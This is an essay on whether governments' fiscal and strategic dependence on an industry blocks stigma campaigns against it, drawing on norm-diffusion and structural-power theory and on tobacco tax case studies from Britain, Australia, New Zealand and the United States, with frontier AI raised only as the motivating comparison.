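# Government dependence on an industry as a barrier to stigma, from tobacco and oil to frontier AI

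## What stigma does to an industry and how government dependence could block it

Stigma is a widely shared judgment that an activity and the people engaged in it are disreputable. Campaigners have tried to attach this judgment to profitable industries including slave-grown sugar, alcohol, tobacco and fossil fuels. They reason that companies that lose their good reputation will also lose customers, staff and political allies, and eventually legal permission to operate as before. The question now arises whether stigma could have the same effects on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems and the companies that build them.

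Campaigners against an industry need officials on their side because only a government can ban a product, license its makers or close its mines. But a government may also tax the industry, own shares in it and buy its products while inspecting the same firms. Each of these ties gives officials something to lose when the industry shrinks. In the same cabinet, a health minister can want people to smoke less while a finance minister wants the revenue from cigarette taxes.

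Fiscal dependence is the share of a government's revenue that comes from an industry and that the government could not soon replace. Governments usually raise money from cigarettes and alcohol through an excise, a tax on the sale or manufacture of one kind of product. Petrostates, whose budgets and exports rely mainly on oil or gas, are the extreme case. A government that gets a tenth of its revenue from an industry, but could raise the same sum within two years by taxing something else, depends on that industry much less than the tenth suggests. Economists would call income from another source that can replace an industry's taxes replacement revenue.

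Strategic dependence means that a government needs an industry to keep energy flowing or to match the power of rivals. Spending money does not end this dependence quickly. Superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task, would be an extreme case. A government that expected a rival to build it first would have a reason to keep its own AI companies strong, whatever its voters thought of them.

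### From disapproval to restriction

Delegitimization is the process by which an industry loses its accepted right to operate, to be heard and to be helped by government. It can lose these rights at different times. Ministers may stop taking a company's calls decades before anyone proposes to shut it down, and they may keep subsidizing a business that most voters dislike.

The process can be divided into three stages. In the first, public disapproval, many people come to think the activity shameful and show it by saying so in surveys, turning down jobs in the industry and selling its shares. In the second, official disapproval, people in office act on that judgment by returning donations, ending subsidies, keeping executives off advisory committees or telling public pension funds to sell. The third is legal restriction, which ranges from limits on advertising to bans on new plants or mines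 to a ban on the product itself.

A minister can denounce an industry while the government keeps collecting taxes from it, so harsh speeches are poor evidence that a government has overcome its dependence. Ending a subsidy saves the government money, though it may lead to job losses. Legal restrictions are the main threat to revenue, but limits on where people may smoke threaten it far less than a ban on selling cigarettes.

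In IPPR's *Anti-fossil fuel norms*, the political theorist Fergus Green gives one reason for campaigners to begin with the first stage instead of taking a proposal straight to lawmakers. Economists have recommended a carbon price since at least 1977, he observes, but few governments have enacted even a moderately ambitious one. Green grants that the industry's power is part of the reason, but he thinks a deeper obstacle is that most people still regard mining, drilling and burning fossil fuels as normal, so a carbon price looks like a costly burden on innocent firms. He argues that regulation becomes much easier once people see a product as toxic or its makers as deviant, and he cites tobacco, asbestos and uranium as examples.

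Regulation did arrive in all three of those industries, so they cannot show how often public disapproval builds up without leading to regulation. The stages also need not come in order, because a law can produce disapproval as well as result from it. Green himself relies on this when he argues that a state that bans new coal mines sends a moral signal.

### How a norm spreads between states

A campaign that wins in one country may still fail if the industry moves to another, so its success depends largely on whether disapproval can spread from government to government. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) is the standard account of this process. In political science, a norm is a shared standard of how actors of a certain kind ought to behave. People who break a norm meet disapproval or stigma, while those who keep it earn praise or, if the norm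 is old and strong enough, no reaction. A taboo is a norm so strong that people hardly consider breaking it, even when they would benefit.

Finnemore and Sikkink argue that a norm can exist even when governments don't obey it, and that the excuses governments make are evidence of it. When they wrote, the United States was still explaining why it had to keep using land mines in South Korea. They argue that without a norm against mines, it would have had nothing to explain. The same reasoning applies to industries. A government that feels obliged to justify its oil licences or its cigarette factory is already under pressure from a norm, even if it doesn't change its policy.

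In their account, a norm's life cycle has three stages. In the first, individuals and organizations called "norm entrepreneurs" persuade an initial group of states to adopt the norm. Once enough states have joined, the rest follow quickly in a "norm cascade", a term borrowed from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Governments may join during the cascade without any pressure at home, because they want to look legitimate, to belong, and to think well of themselves. The last stage is internalization, when people stop debating the matter, as few now debate whether women should vote.

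A norm rarely tips from slow persuasion into a cascade before about a third of all countries have accepted it. Women's suffrage took from the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 until 1930 to win over twenty countries, roughly a third of those then existing, and some forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years. Support for a ban on land mines grew much faster. Sixty countries, again about a third, supported one by May 1997, and 124 backed the Ottawa treaty that December. The one-third figure is a pattern drawn from a few cases. Finnemore and Sikkink say that nobody has a theory of why tipping happens and that many norms never get that far.

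It also matters which states adopt the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm's aim would fail or suffer badly without it. France and Britain both produced land mines, so their decision in mid-1997 to support the treaty mattered more than the same decision by a country that had never made them. But critical states need not be unanimous, since the norm spread even though the United States stayed out. Petrova, who examined the land-mine treaty and the 2008 convention on cluster munitions, argues that opposition from great powers can help a norm take off when campaigners and leading states are pushing for the change together.

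Land mines are a favourable case, though, because a mine harms people where it lies, so every state that gives mines up makes some people safer whatever the United States does. With carbon dioxide, by contrast, fuel that one country leaves in the ground may be replaced by fuel from another. If the aim is to prevent a dangerous technology from existing anywhere, a single capable state that refuses can defeat it. How many states are critical therefore depends on what the norm is meant to achieve, and for some aims the one-third rule is close to irrelevant.

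This matters for the strategy that Green recommends in the IPPR article, which is to start with bans where the industry is weakest. Most countries have no coal to mine, so they would lose almost nothing by banning new coal mines. As more of them do so, their number could embarrass countries such as Australia, which had 57 major new coal projects in planning when he wrote. This is a sensible way to reach a third of all states, but the early joiners are the ones with nothing to lose, so the count could pass that threshold without a single dependent government changing its mind. Further progress would then depend on embarrassment mattering more to those governments than coal revenue. Green expects embarrassment to help, since Australia's own opponents of coal can use the pressure from abroad, but he concedes that production may move to countries that haven't banned new mines.

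Some activities are also easier to stigmatize than others. Finnemore and Sikkink report a view that campaigns do best when they can show bodily harm to innocent people and a short chain from cause to injury. That would explain why the movement against slavery succeeded while a temperance movement run by many of the same people did not reach its tipping point. It would also explain why norms against smoking strengthened once the public learned about second-hand smoke. The political scientist Richard Price doubts that the nature of the harm determines what gets stigmatized. He argues that chemical weapons are no more terrible than other weapons that states never banned.

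### Structural power

None of this explains why a government might still protect an industry that its voters have turned against. In the 1970s two American scholars argued that business can influence governments without bribes or lobbying, because governments fear that it will invest less. Political scientists now call this structural power.

Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale, made the case in *Politics and Markets* (1977). As Blokland recounts it in *Politics is no Match for Business*, jobs, prices and growth in a market economy depend largely on the decisions of private firms. High unemployment can bring a government down, but officials cannot order companies to invest or hire, so they have to offer incentives. An official who understands this will defer to business without being "bribed, duped, or pressured", and even without liking businessmen much.

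Blokland's example is Tesla's car factory in Brandenburg, a German state of about two and a half million people. Tesla invested roughly five billion euros and planned for 12,000 workers at the outset. Other German states also wanted the plant, and politicians in one of them blamed each other for losing it. In Brandenburg, Social Democratic ministers worked to remove obstacles, from zoning plans to a railway station that had to be moved two kilometres. This kind of deference bends the law, but legal procedures also slow it down. Residents and environmental groups used the permit process to object, and the factory, which was due to start production in July 2021, didn't open until March 2022.

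Lindblom made the point more forcefully in a 1982 article, "The Market as Prison". *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (Farrelly, 2007) summarizes the article's central idea that many reforms trigger their own punishment. If a government doubled the minimum wage overnight, employers would cut jobs and move capital abroad, each for its own reasons, and voters would blame the government. No party wants that blame, so none proposes the increase, and the punishment deters the reform without having to be carried out.

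*Revising state theory* (Block, 1987) reprints a 1977 essay that lays out the mechanism in more detail. In it, the sociologist Fred Block asked why governments of every political colour tend to avoid measures that hurt investors. His first reason is that governments depend on taxes and loans, and both shrink when economic activity falls. His second is that voters turn against a government that presides over unemployment and shortages. Since private investors largely decide how much economic activity there is, they hold a veto even if they never meet, agree or think about politics.

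The veto works through what Block called business confidence, the sum of many separate guesses about whether a country is a good place to put money. He traced what happens when a left-wing government wins an election and begins large reforms, using Chile under Salvador Allende as one of his models. Speculators expect inflation and sell the currency. The government can then drop its programme or impose controls on prices, imports and foreign exchange. If it chooses controls, firms see their profits and savings at risk and stop investing. Unemployment rises, the government's support collapses, and it loses office by a vote or a coup. None of this requires anyone to conspire, and Block thought lobbying played only a secondary role.

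Businesses still pay to influence public opinion. Mobil Oil, for example, bought a newspaper advertisement attacking Lindblom's book, according to a 1978 review of the book in The New York Review of Books.

Lindblom and Block were writing about investors as a whole. A stigma campaign targets one industry, so officials risk losing considerably less investment. Officials who consider restricting that industry have to guess how much its investment would fall and whether investors elsewhere would also pull back. Block's description suggests that they might, because business confidence is crude and doesn't separate special cases from general threats. Stigma could reduce this risk, because companies that also regard the industry as disreputable have less reason to read a law against it as a warning to themselves.

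Block's veto also fails during major wars and depressions. In a major war, governments control the movement of capital, military orders keep the economy busy, and firms that disrupted it would look unpatriotic. In a depression, firms have little investment left to withdraw, and officials pay more attention to popular demands. According to Block, states have taken on large new powers in these periods. War weakens the hold a weapons or fuel industry has over the government as an investor, but it also makes the government need the industry's products more.

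### What the critics of structural power found

In 1988, Przeworski and Wallerstein modeled the theory formally in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* and concluded that, in a static sense, it is false. With the right taxes and transfers, a government can shift almost any share of consumption from owners to wage earners while private investment continues.

A tax on the profits that owners spend on themselves need not discourage investment if the rate stays constant. Suppose the government takes a fraction *t* of those profits and nothing from the profits owners reinvest. An owner who reinvests one euro at a return of *r* gives up 1 − *t* of spending today and gets (1 + *r*)(1 − *t*) later. The ratio of the later amount to the earlier one is 1 + *r* at any tax rate, so the tax gives the owner no reason to invest less. An expected increase, however, can discourage investment until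 it takes effect. If owners earn 10 percent and expect the tax to go from 20 to 40 percent, the ratio becomes 1.1 × 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 0.825, and they do better to take the money out now.

Przeworski and Wallerstein's result is of limited use to campaigners. They usually want to shrink the industry they stigmatize, and a tax that doesn't reduce investment won't do that. But the result does bear on how governments could replace the lost revenue. If they can tax profits in the rest of the economy without deterring investors, they can replace it more easily than Block's essay suggests.

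Governments still seem to act on the fear. Swank (1992), in *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations*, found that low business investment went together with corporate tax cuts in sixteen rich democracies from 1965 to 1984, more so during economic crises. That fits structural power, though governments might also cut taxes in a slump to revive demand.

Another criticism is that publicity can weaken an industry's political influence. The main finding of Culpepper's *Business Power and Democratic Politics* is that "business power goes down as political salience goes up", where salience is how much the public cares about an issue. Managers and their experts usually get their way on technical questions that few people follow, but politicians have a reason to side with voters who are paying attention. *American Affairs* cites a related result by the political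 scientist Mark A. Smith, who examined more than two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position. The Chamber, one of the country's biggest spenders on lobbying, tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side.

If this is right, stigma weakens an industry by making people both disapprove of it and pay attention to it. But attention is scarce, and Culpepper (2021) stresses in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* that the public can discipline politicians on only a small number of issues at once. Attention also doesn't always favour the critics of business, since jobs are a salient issue too. When Swiss companies faced a popular vote on an inheritance tax, they presented the tax as a killer of small and medium-sized firms and helped to turn opinion against it.

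Scandals can overcome the shortage of attention. *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, 2026) studies them as moments when broad support for regulating large technology companies can form. However, according to Prospect's review of *Billionaire Backlash*, a book by Culpepper and Taeku Lee, scandals lose their force where people have already made up their minds, as many Americans have on climate. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, Republicans and Democrats never agreed on what the scandal meant, and the chance for regulation passed.

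After the financial crisis, Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary put punishing taxes on foreign banks and campaigned to bring finance back under national ownership, but it kept its bargains with German carmakers. This is the strongest counterexample to the idea that all investors share a single veto. Culpepper concludes that structural power belongs to the particular firms on which a country's growth depends. He also treats the dependence as mutual, since American technology companies in Ireland rely on the Irish government to keep taxes low and defend their interests in Brussels. A government that an industry needs can therefore bargain with it instead of simply giving way.

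### A test for when a government will side with the campaign

These arguments pull in several directions, and it is useful to have one rule that keeps the parts distinct. A government sides with the campaign, on a particular measure, when

*B* > (*R* − *R′*) + *G* + *S*

*B* is the benefit to the government, meaning the harm that the measure averts plus the political gain from acting. *R* is the revenue lost and *R′* the replacement revenue. *G* is the growth lost, and *S* the security lost relative to rivals. To avoid double counting, *R* should include only the taxes that the industry itself pays, while *G* includes lost wages, investment and taxes elsewhere. All the terms must cover the same period and use the same unit, such as billions a year. Votes and security have no market price, so they are valued at the sum that ministers would be willing to give up for them.

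Suppose a country is considering closing an industry that pays 10 billion a year in taxes. The treasury could raise 6 billion of that elsewhere, leaving a loss of 4 billion. Officials also expect to lose 3 billion in growth and value the loss of security at 1 billion, so the right-hand side is 8 billion. They put the benefit of closure, *B*, at 5 billion, of which 4 billion is harm averted and 1 billion is political gain, so the government leaves the industry alone. A campaign then makes the industry disreputable. The harm has not changed, but voters now reward politicians who act, and the political gain rises to 6 billion. This raises *B* to 10 billion, and the government now favours closing the industry. The table gives this example and two variations, all with invented numbers.

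| Case (billions a year, invented) | *B* | *R* − *R′* | *G* | *S* | Total cost | Government acts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the campaign | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 | No |
| After the campaign | 10 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 | Yes |
| After the campaign, with a strong rival abroad | 10 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 16 | No |
| No campaign, but full replacement revenue | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | Yes |

Stigma mainly affects *B*. Voters punish politicians who protect the industry, foreign governments think less of them, and officials start to count harms they used to overlook. The campaign that succeeds in the second row fails in the third because a rival state would gain from the country's restraint. The last row has no campaign, but a good substitute tax achieves the same result as stigma did in the second.

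Officials act on their expectations, which may be wrong. Structural power operates largely through *G*, so an industry that can persuade ministers that *G* is large has much of the power it needs, whether or not the loss would occur. Of all the terms, *S* depends most on other governments. If rivals accept the same norm and keep to it, a government loses less security through restraint, which is one reason critical states matter so much.

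The rule treats a government as a single decision-maker, but real governments contain ministries with their own budgets and their own voters to please. The rule also has to be applied to one measure at a time, because the same government may ban an industry's advertising, where the right-hand side is small, and refuse to restrict its production. Dependence makes a government unable to pass a measure, rather than just reluctant, only when no *B* that a campaign could realistically produce would exceed the right-hand side.

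Five features of an industry decide how close a government comes to it.

- Size comes first, as a share of the budget or the economy. An industry that pays 1 percent of a government's revenue is a nuisance to lose. One that pays half of it supports the salaries of the officials who would write the ban.
- Concentration makes the threat of loss more believable, since a few boardroom decisions can carry it out and a single region may depend on the result. A handful of competing firms is weaker than one, however. Once British ministers had settled on tougher rules for large banks after the financial crisis, Culpepper reports, each bank fought for its own interests and the common front dissolved.
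- Ease of replacement differs a great deal between the terms. A competent treasury can usually find another tax, given time. It cannot so easily find another source of electricity, or another way to keep up with a rival's weapons.
- How soon the loss is felt matters because elections come every few years. Tax receipts and jobs disappear in the first budget after a ban, while the illnesses or floods that the ban prevents may lie decades ahead, under some other government.
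- Whether the same treasury pays for the harm determines how much of it enters *B* as money. A state that runs the hospitals gets back part of the revenue it gives up on cigarettes, though it may also pay pensions for longer. A state that exports coal collects the royalties at home, and most of the damage from the smoke and the warming falls on people who pay their taxes somewhere else.

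## Tobacco tax revenue and the campaign against smoking

In 1950, when Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published their first study linking smoking to lung cancer, tobacco duty supplied about 15 percent of the British government's revenue. In January 1954 the health minister, Iain Macleod, reminded a Treasury colleague that "the Welfare State and much else is based on tobacco smoking". Britain's later campaign against smoking counts against the idea that fiscal dependence protects an industry's reputation. The country took cigarette advertisements off television in 1965, when the duty still raised roughly a tenth of revenue, and England had banned smoking inside pubs by the end of 2007.

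Part of the explanation is that the government came to depend less on tobacco. Tobacco duty now makes up 0.6 percent of British receipts, according to *Tobacco duties*, a guide by the OBR, Britain's official budget forecaster. The cash raised grew from about £600 million a year to about £8 billion, but consumer prices rose faster, and total receipts grew much faster still as other taxes expanded. Other revenue replaced tobacco duty over seven decades, mostly for reasons unrelated to smoking, so no chancellor ever had to find 15 percent of the budget elsewhere in a single year.

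Other rich countries are in a similar position. Canada's federal tobacco duties raised C$2.6 billion in 2023–24, just under 0.6 percent of federal revenue, based on figures in the Parliamentary Budget Officer's *Modelling Other Excise Taxes and Duties*. In the United States, all federal excises together, including those on fuel and alcohol, made up about 2 percent of federal revenue in 2025, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Federal Excise Tax Revenues* (2026), so tobacco's share must have been smaller.

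Indonesia is closer to 1960s Britain. It grows tobacco, about two-thirds of its men smoke, and its cigarette excise raised some 213 trillion rupiah in 2023, between 7 and 8 percent of state revenue. (In China, the state also owns the cigarette maker, so it collects profits as well as tax.) In September 2025 Indonesia's finance minister, Purbaya Yudhi Sadewa, announced that the excise would not rise in 2026 and spoke of keeping the industry and its jobs alive. A higher tax would probably have raised more money, so in the terms of the rule set out earlier, he was worried about growth, *G*, more than revenue.

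### Why a treasury can profit from discouraging smoking

Governments in rich countries turned against smoking while the money still mattered, so the shrinking share can't be the whole story. The rest of it is arithmetic. A government collects

*R* = *tQ*(*p*)

where *t* is the tax on each pack, *p* is the price in the shop and *Q*(*p*) is the number of taxed packs that people buy at that price. (In the earlier rule *R* stood for revenue lost. Here it is revenue collected.) Suppose that makers and shops pass the tax on in full, so each extra cent of tax adds a cent to the price. A small tax rise brings in more from every pack that people still buy, and loses the whole tax on every pack that they stop buying:

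d*R*/d*t* = *Q* + *t* × d*Q*/d*p* = *Q*(1 − *s*|*e*|)

Here *s* is the tax share of the price, *t*/*p*, and *e* is the price elasticity of taxed sales, the percentage change in taxed sales when the price rises by 1 percent. The elasticity is negative, and |*e*| is its size. Revenue therefore rises with the tax as long as *s*|*e*| is below 1.

A higher tobacco tax can reduce smoking and raise government revenue at the same time. If a pack sells for 10, of which 6 is tax, a tax increase of 1.5 raises the price to 11.5, or by 15 percent. With a price elasticity of demand of −0.4, sales fall by about 6 percent (0.4 × 15). The treasury then collects 7.5 on each of 94 packs instead of 6 on each of 100, so its revenue rises from 600 to 705, or by 17.5 percent.

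The condition is easy to meet. Since tax can't be more than the whole price, a tax rise always increases revenue when |*e*| is below 1. With a tax share of 60 percent, |*e*| would have to exceed 1.67 before a rise reduced revenue. Traditional estimates for cigarettes lie between −0.2 and −0.7, according to the Parliamentary Budget Office (2026), which costs policies for Australia's parliament. Demand responded so little to price because smokers are addicted and for a long time had few substitutes.

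This gave campaigners an unusual advantage. A tax rise increases revenue, making the revenue loss in the earlier rule negative, so a government could act against smoking even if it cared little about health. Stigma also made the tax easier to pass, because voters who disapprove of smoking don't mind smokers paying more. Some campaigns also secured part of the revenue for tobacco control. California's cigarette tax rose from 10 to 35 cents a pack in 1989 under a ballot measure that reserved a fifth of the new money for this purpose, including advertisements urging smokers to quit.

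A government that bans cigarettes, however, loses all the tax revenue from their sale. This helps explain why governments that denounce cigarettes have taxed them heavily for decades but hardly ever banned them.

Disapproval also reduces tax revenue, because it lowers sales at any given price. If sales fall by 3 percent a year for reasons other than price, the tax has to rise by about 3 ÷ (1 − *s*|*e*|) percent a year to keep revenue level. That is roughly 4 percent for the pack above, and nearly 10 percent with a tax share of 77 percent and an elasticity of −0.9. A treasury that wants steady revenue from a product people are giving up must keep raising the rate, and each rise makes the next one bring in less. British governments have raised cigarette duty faster than inflation every year since 2010, usually by two percentage points, and receipts have still declined.

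### The industry's claim that tax rises lose revenue

Tobacco companies have long warned finance ministries that higher taxes will bring in less money. *What is Known About Tobacco Industry Efforts to Influence Tobacco Tax* (Smith, Savell and Gilmore, 2013) reviewed 36 studies of the industry's lobbying between 1985 and 2010. In six of them, companies argued that a tax rise would reduce revenue or yield less than officials predicted. The review compared this claim with a 2011 assessment by the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which found that tobacco tax increases lead to more revenue. WHO's manual for tax officials (2021) lists "revenue reduction" as one of five scare tactics, along with warnings about smuggling, lawsuits, harm to the poor and job losses.

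The tobacco companies' arguments were not very consistent. In some places they denied that higher prices reduce smoking, but in South Africa they argued that a tax rise would destroy jobs because people would smoke less.

The industry's most common argument concerned smuggling, and its main example was Canada. In the early 1990s it persuaded Canada to reverse a tobacco tax increase by arguing that smuggling was growing. Smith and colleagues report that smoking among young people then rose, that smuggling did not fall significantly, and that the industry had been directly involved in the smuggling. They also note that the countries with the most smuggling are not the ones with the highest taxes. However, most of the studies they reviewed concern North America between the mid-1980s and the mid-1990s, when taxes were a smaller part of the price than they are now in the most heavily taxed markets.

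Under the formula, a tax rise loses money only if |*e*| exceeds 1/*s*. With a tax share of 77 percent, the break-even point is 1.30, far above the traditional estimates. But the elasticity that matters is for *taxed* sales, since the treasury loses the revenue whether a smoker quits or switches to smuggled packs. The Parliamentary Budget Office notes that studies allowing for switching between products and sellers have found elasticities as large as −1.48, and at that value a rise loses money. So the claim has been false for most countries and most tax rises, but it can be true where tax makes up most of the price and untaxed cigarettes are easy to buy.

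The industry's weaker claim, that tax rises bring in less than officials predict, is better supported. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) acknowledges that its early forecasts showed receipts growing after 2011–12, but they fell. Between November 2022 and November 2025, it cut its forecast of receipts for 2027–28 by £2.7 billion, citing vapes, lightly taxed heated tobacco and the return of shopping abroad after the pandemic.

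### Australia

Australian cigarettes are among the most expensive in the world. In the Parliamentary Budget Office's figures for 2026–27, a legal factory-made cigarette costs A$2.29, of which A$1.76 is excise and sales tax. An illicit one costs about 69 cents. Someone who smokes 13 a day spends A$10,892 a year on legal cigarettes or A$3,277 on illicit ones.

Revenue from the excise peaked at A$16.3 billion in 2019–20, according to Oxford Economics' *Reset excise and strengthen enforcement to cut illicit tobacco*. That was a little over 3 percent of the federal government's revenue. By 2024–25 the official estimate had fallen to about A$7.4 billion. The May 2026 budget forecast A$4.1 billion for 2025–26, according to Shteyman's AAP news report *Up in smoke*, and A$3.6 billion for 2026–27. The tax on each cigarette rose throughout, so the number of taxed cigarettes must have fallen by more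 than three-quarters in six years.

Officials kept expecting the fall in tobacco revenue to slow down. The March 2025 budget papers showed a much steeper decline than earlier forecasts, according to the University of Sydney's *Tobacco excise revenue has tanked* (2025). Nine months later the Treasury cut its tobacco forecast by A$8.2 billion over four years, according to Shteyman's *Budget takes $8.2b hit thanks to black market tobacco*, and the May 2026 budget cut a further A$8 billion over five years. In its 2023–24 budget, the government expected tobacco to raise A$14.7 billion in 2026–27. Three years later it expected less than a quarter of that, according to the Parliamentary Budget Office's *2026-27 Medium-Term Budget Outlook*.

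Quitting seems unlikely to explain most of the lost revenue, though if it did, the loss would be the campaign's greatest success. The share of Australians aged 14 and over who smoke did fall, from 29.1 percent in 1993 to 7.8 percent in 2025, according to the main official household survey. But the Parliamentary Budget Office also cites polling by Roy Morgan, which found that 17.4 percent of adults smoked or vaped in 2025, almost the same as in 2014. Wastewater tests it cites indicate that nicotine consumption rose by nearly 40 percent between 2017 and 2025, while the population grew by 14 percent. Vaping accounts for some of that nicotine.

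Nobody knows the exact size of the illicit market. The Coalition Taskforce to Tackle Illegal Tobacco's *The Illicit Tobacco Crisis in Australia*, written for the main opposition parties, collects the official estimates. The tax office put the illicit share at about 25 percent of tobacco consumption in 2023–24 but warned that its method might be missing a lot. The commissioner for illicit tobacco estimated 50 to 60 percent for the following year, and the national statistics bureau estimated 69 percent. The Parliamentary Budget Office cites about 80 percent for 2025. The differences in method exaggerate how fast the market grew, but excise receipts also suggest growth. At about A$1.50 of excise per cigarette, receipts of A$4.1 billion correspond to roughly 2.7 billion taxed cigarettes, counting loose tobacco as its equivalent. Border officers had seized 2.53 billion illicit cigarettes the year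 before.

The formula explains the reversal. The tax share is 0.77 and the Parliamentary Budget Office assumes an own-price elasticity of −0.9, so a higher tax would still raise revenue if smokers could respond only by smoking less. But the Office also assumes that smokers switch between legal and illegal sellers with a cross-price elasticity of 1. On a crude reading, a 1 percent rise in the legal price then reduces legal sales by another 1 percent, which makes the total elasticity about −1.9.

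| Case | Tax share *s* | Size of elasticity | *s* × size | Revenue when the tax goes up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pack at 10 with 6 of tax | 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.24 | Rises |
| Australia, if smokers only cut down | 0.77 | 0.9 | 0.69 | Rises |
| Australia, if smokers also switch to illicit sellers | 0.77 | 1.9 | 1.46 | Falls |

The last row may even be too optimistic about tax revenue. The illicit market is about three times the size of the legal one, so if illicit sales grow by 1 percent by taking sales from the legal market, legal sales shrink by about 3 percent. The office also assumes that consumers take up to two years to change what they buy, so a tax rise can look like a success in its first budget, before the losses appear.

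Cutting the tax is much less attractive than the table might suggest. In August 2026 Pauline Hanson, leader of the right-wing party One Nation, called for a 75 percent cut in the excise (Howell, 2026, *What Jim Chalmers isn't telling you about the tobacco excise*). Each legal cigarette would then bring in a quarter of the present excise, so legal sales would have to quadruple to maintain revenue. Since the Parliamentary Budget Office assumes that legal tobacco has about a quarter of the market, every illicit smoker in Australia would have to switch to legal tobacco. Legal cigarettes would still cost around A$1.00 each, well above the illicit price of 69 cents, and illicit sellers could lower their prices in response. The office expects tobacco companies to keep some of the difference as profit after a small cut.

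A moderate cut has more serious supporters. Lachlan Vass, a researcher at the think tank e61, told Shteyman that the tax should return at least to its 2019 level, with more enforcement, though he doubted that a cut alone would dislodge entrenched distribution networks. Ritchies IGA, a supermarket group that sells cigarettes, commissioned modelling, released through Medianet, in which that policy adds A$3.1 billion over the budget period. The figures depend on the enforcement working. Economics for Health's *Cutting the Tobacco Excise Won’t Stop the Illegal Trade* (2026) rejects the approach altogether.

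Enforcement does seem to increase legal sales. Legal cigarette sales in Queensland rose by 55 percent after the state imposed harsher laws on the black market, according to The Queenslander's *Legal cigarette sales soar after black market crackdown* (2026). This benefits the federal treasury, so a finance minister who once gained from fewer cigarette sales now gains when the legal industry wins its customers back.

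The treasurer, Jim Chalmers, has so far refused to cut the excise, "as Big Tobacco would like us to do". He says he wants receipts to fall because more people are quitting smoking, not because of organised crime. He can hold out because, on the Parliamentary Budget Office's figures, tobacco now supplies less than half a percent of federal revenue and most of the loss has already happened. The government still has to replace the lost revenue, and John Kehoe of the *Australian Financial Review* argues that it is doing so with higher taxes on capital income, according to MacroBusiness' *Excise revenue collapse backs federal budget into a corner* (2026). The government hasn't described its tax changes that way, but in practice replacing the revenue means that people who never smoked pay more tax.

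The political consensus has weakened more than the budget. In September 2026 the Coalition, the main opposition alliance, also proposed a deep cut to the excise. In a statement published by The AIMN as *Coalition walks away after decades of bipartisanship in tobacco control policy* (2026), the Public Health Association of Australia called this the end of decades of bipartisanship and warned that more children could become addicted. Cigarettes are still not respectable, and the parties that want to cut the tax talk about gangs and lost revenue. But a tax cut that suits the tobacco companies has become easier to defend as a measure against crime.

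### New Zealand and Britain

New Zealand is the clearest case of a government using tobacco revenue as a reason to abandon a restriction. In December 2022 its parliament passed a law that permanently banned sales to anyone born in 2009 or later, cut the nicotine allowed in cigarettes to very low levels, and reduced the number of shops that could sell them from about 6,000 to 600. After the 2023 election a new three-party coalition agreed to repeal all three of these main measures, and did so in February 2024 under urgency, without public hearings and before any of them had taken effect.

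The National Party had promised income tax cuts and planned to pay for part of them by taxing foreign buyers of expensive houses, but one of its partners, New Zealand First, had just vetoed that tax. In a television interview in November 2023, Nicola Willis, National's incoming finance minister, listed repealing the smoking law among the other sources of money that would help, and put its effect on the government's books at about NZ$1 billion. The prime minister, Christopher Luxon, stressed different reasons, mainly that the law would feed a black market and attract crime to the few shops still selling tobacco.

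Even if all of it had fallen in a single year, the sum would have been under 1 percent of the country's tax revenue, so New Zealand would have looked free to act on a long-run measure of dependence. The money mattered because the coalition had lost a source of replacement revenue within weeks of needing it, and the repeal was available at once. How much it mattered relative to the other motives is hard to say. New Zealand First had already campaigned against the law, and in July 2024 the same government gave up revenue by halving the excise on heated tobacco.

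Britain has adopted the first of New Zealand's three measures without the other two. Its ban, which became law in 2026, also covers everyone born on or after 1 January 2009. It will first have a practical effect on 1 January 2027, when the oldest of them turn 18. The OBR has included the ban in its forecasts since October 2024 and expects it to reduce receipts by only £0.1 billion a year by 2029–30. The OBR's latest *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) forecasts that tobacco duty receipts will fall from £7 billion in 2026–27 to £6 billion in 2031–32. It forecasts that a new duty on vaping will raise £0.7 billion in 2031–32, several times the amount by which the ban is expected to reduce receipts in 2029–30.

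A generational ban costs the treasury little because it removes future customers rather than current ones. The loss grows by one year's worth of young adults at a time, many of whom would not have smoked. That comparison suggests that most of Willis's billion came from the nicotine limit and the shop closures, which would have affected people who already smoked. Because the loss grows slowly, today's chancellor gives up almost nothing, and the larger losses fall to governments in the 2040s and later. Any of them could repeal the law, but by then there may be too few smokers for the revenue to justify a political dispute.

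In Britain, a £16 pack carries about £12.40 in duty and VAT at the rates the OBR gives, or 77 percent of the price, the same share as in Australia. But British receipts are falling by about 1 percent this year, while Australia's fell by nearly half the year before. The tax share determines how much switching to untaxed cigarettes a treasury can tolerate, while the amount of switching depends on how easily people can buy them.

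### American states and the 1998 settlement

American states acquired a new stake in cigarette sales by suing the industry. In November 1998, 46 of them settled with the four largest cigarette makers over the cost of treating sick smokers. The companies accepted limits on their marketing and agreed to make annual payments with no end date, worth an estimated $206 billion over the first 25 years. Within days they raised their prices by about 45 cents a pack, so the settlement was in effect a national cigarette tax, although no legislature had voted on it.

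The payments rise each year with inflation, or by 3 percent if inflation is lower, and they fall when the companies ship fewer cigarettes nationally. If shipments are 10 percent below their 1997 level, the payment drops by 9.8 percent. When shipments decline by about 3 percent a year, the two adjustments roughly cancel out and the states' income stays level before accounting for inflation, but it falls if smoking declines faster than that.

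The companies' payments give each state less reason to go easy on smoking than they seem to, because each state receives a fixed share of a national total. Suppose a state has 2 percent of the country's cigarette sales and receives 2 percent of the payments. If it cuts its own sales by a tenth, national shipments fall by 0.2 percent, and its payment falls by the same percentage. It bears a fiftieth of the loss, and the other states bear the rest. It also keeps all the revenue from its own cigarette tax, so raising that tax remains profitable, and nearly every state has done so since 1998. The states' common interest was in the companies staying solvent and continuing to make payments that no state could replace.

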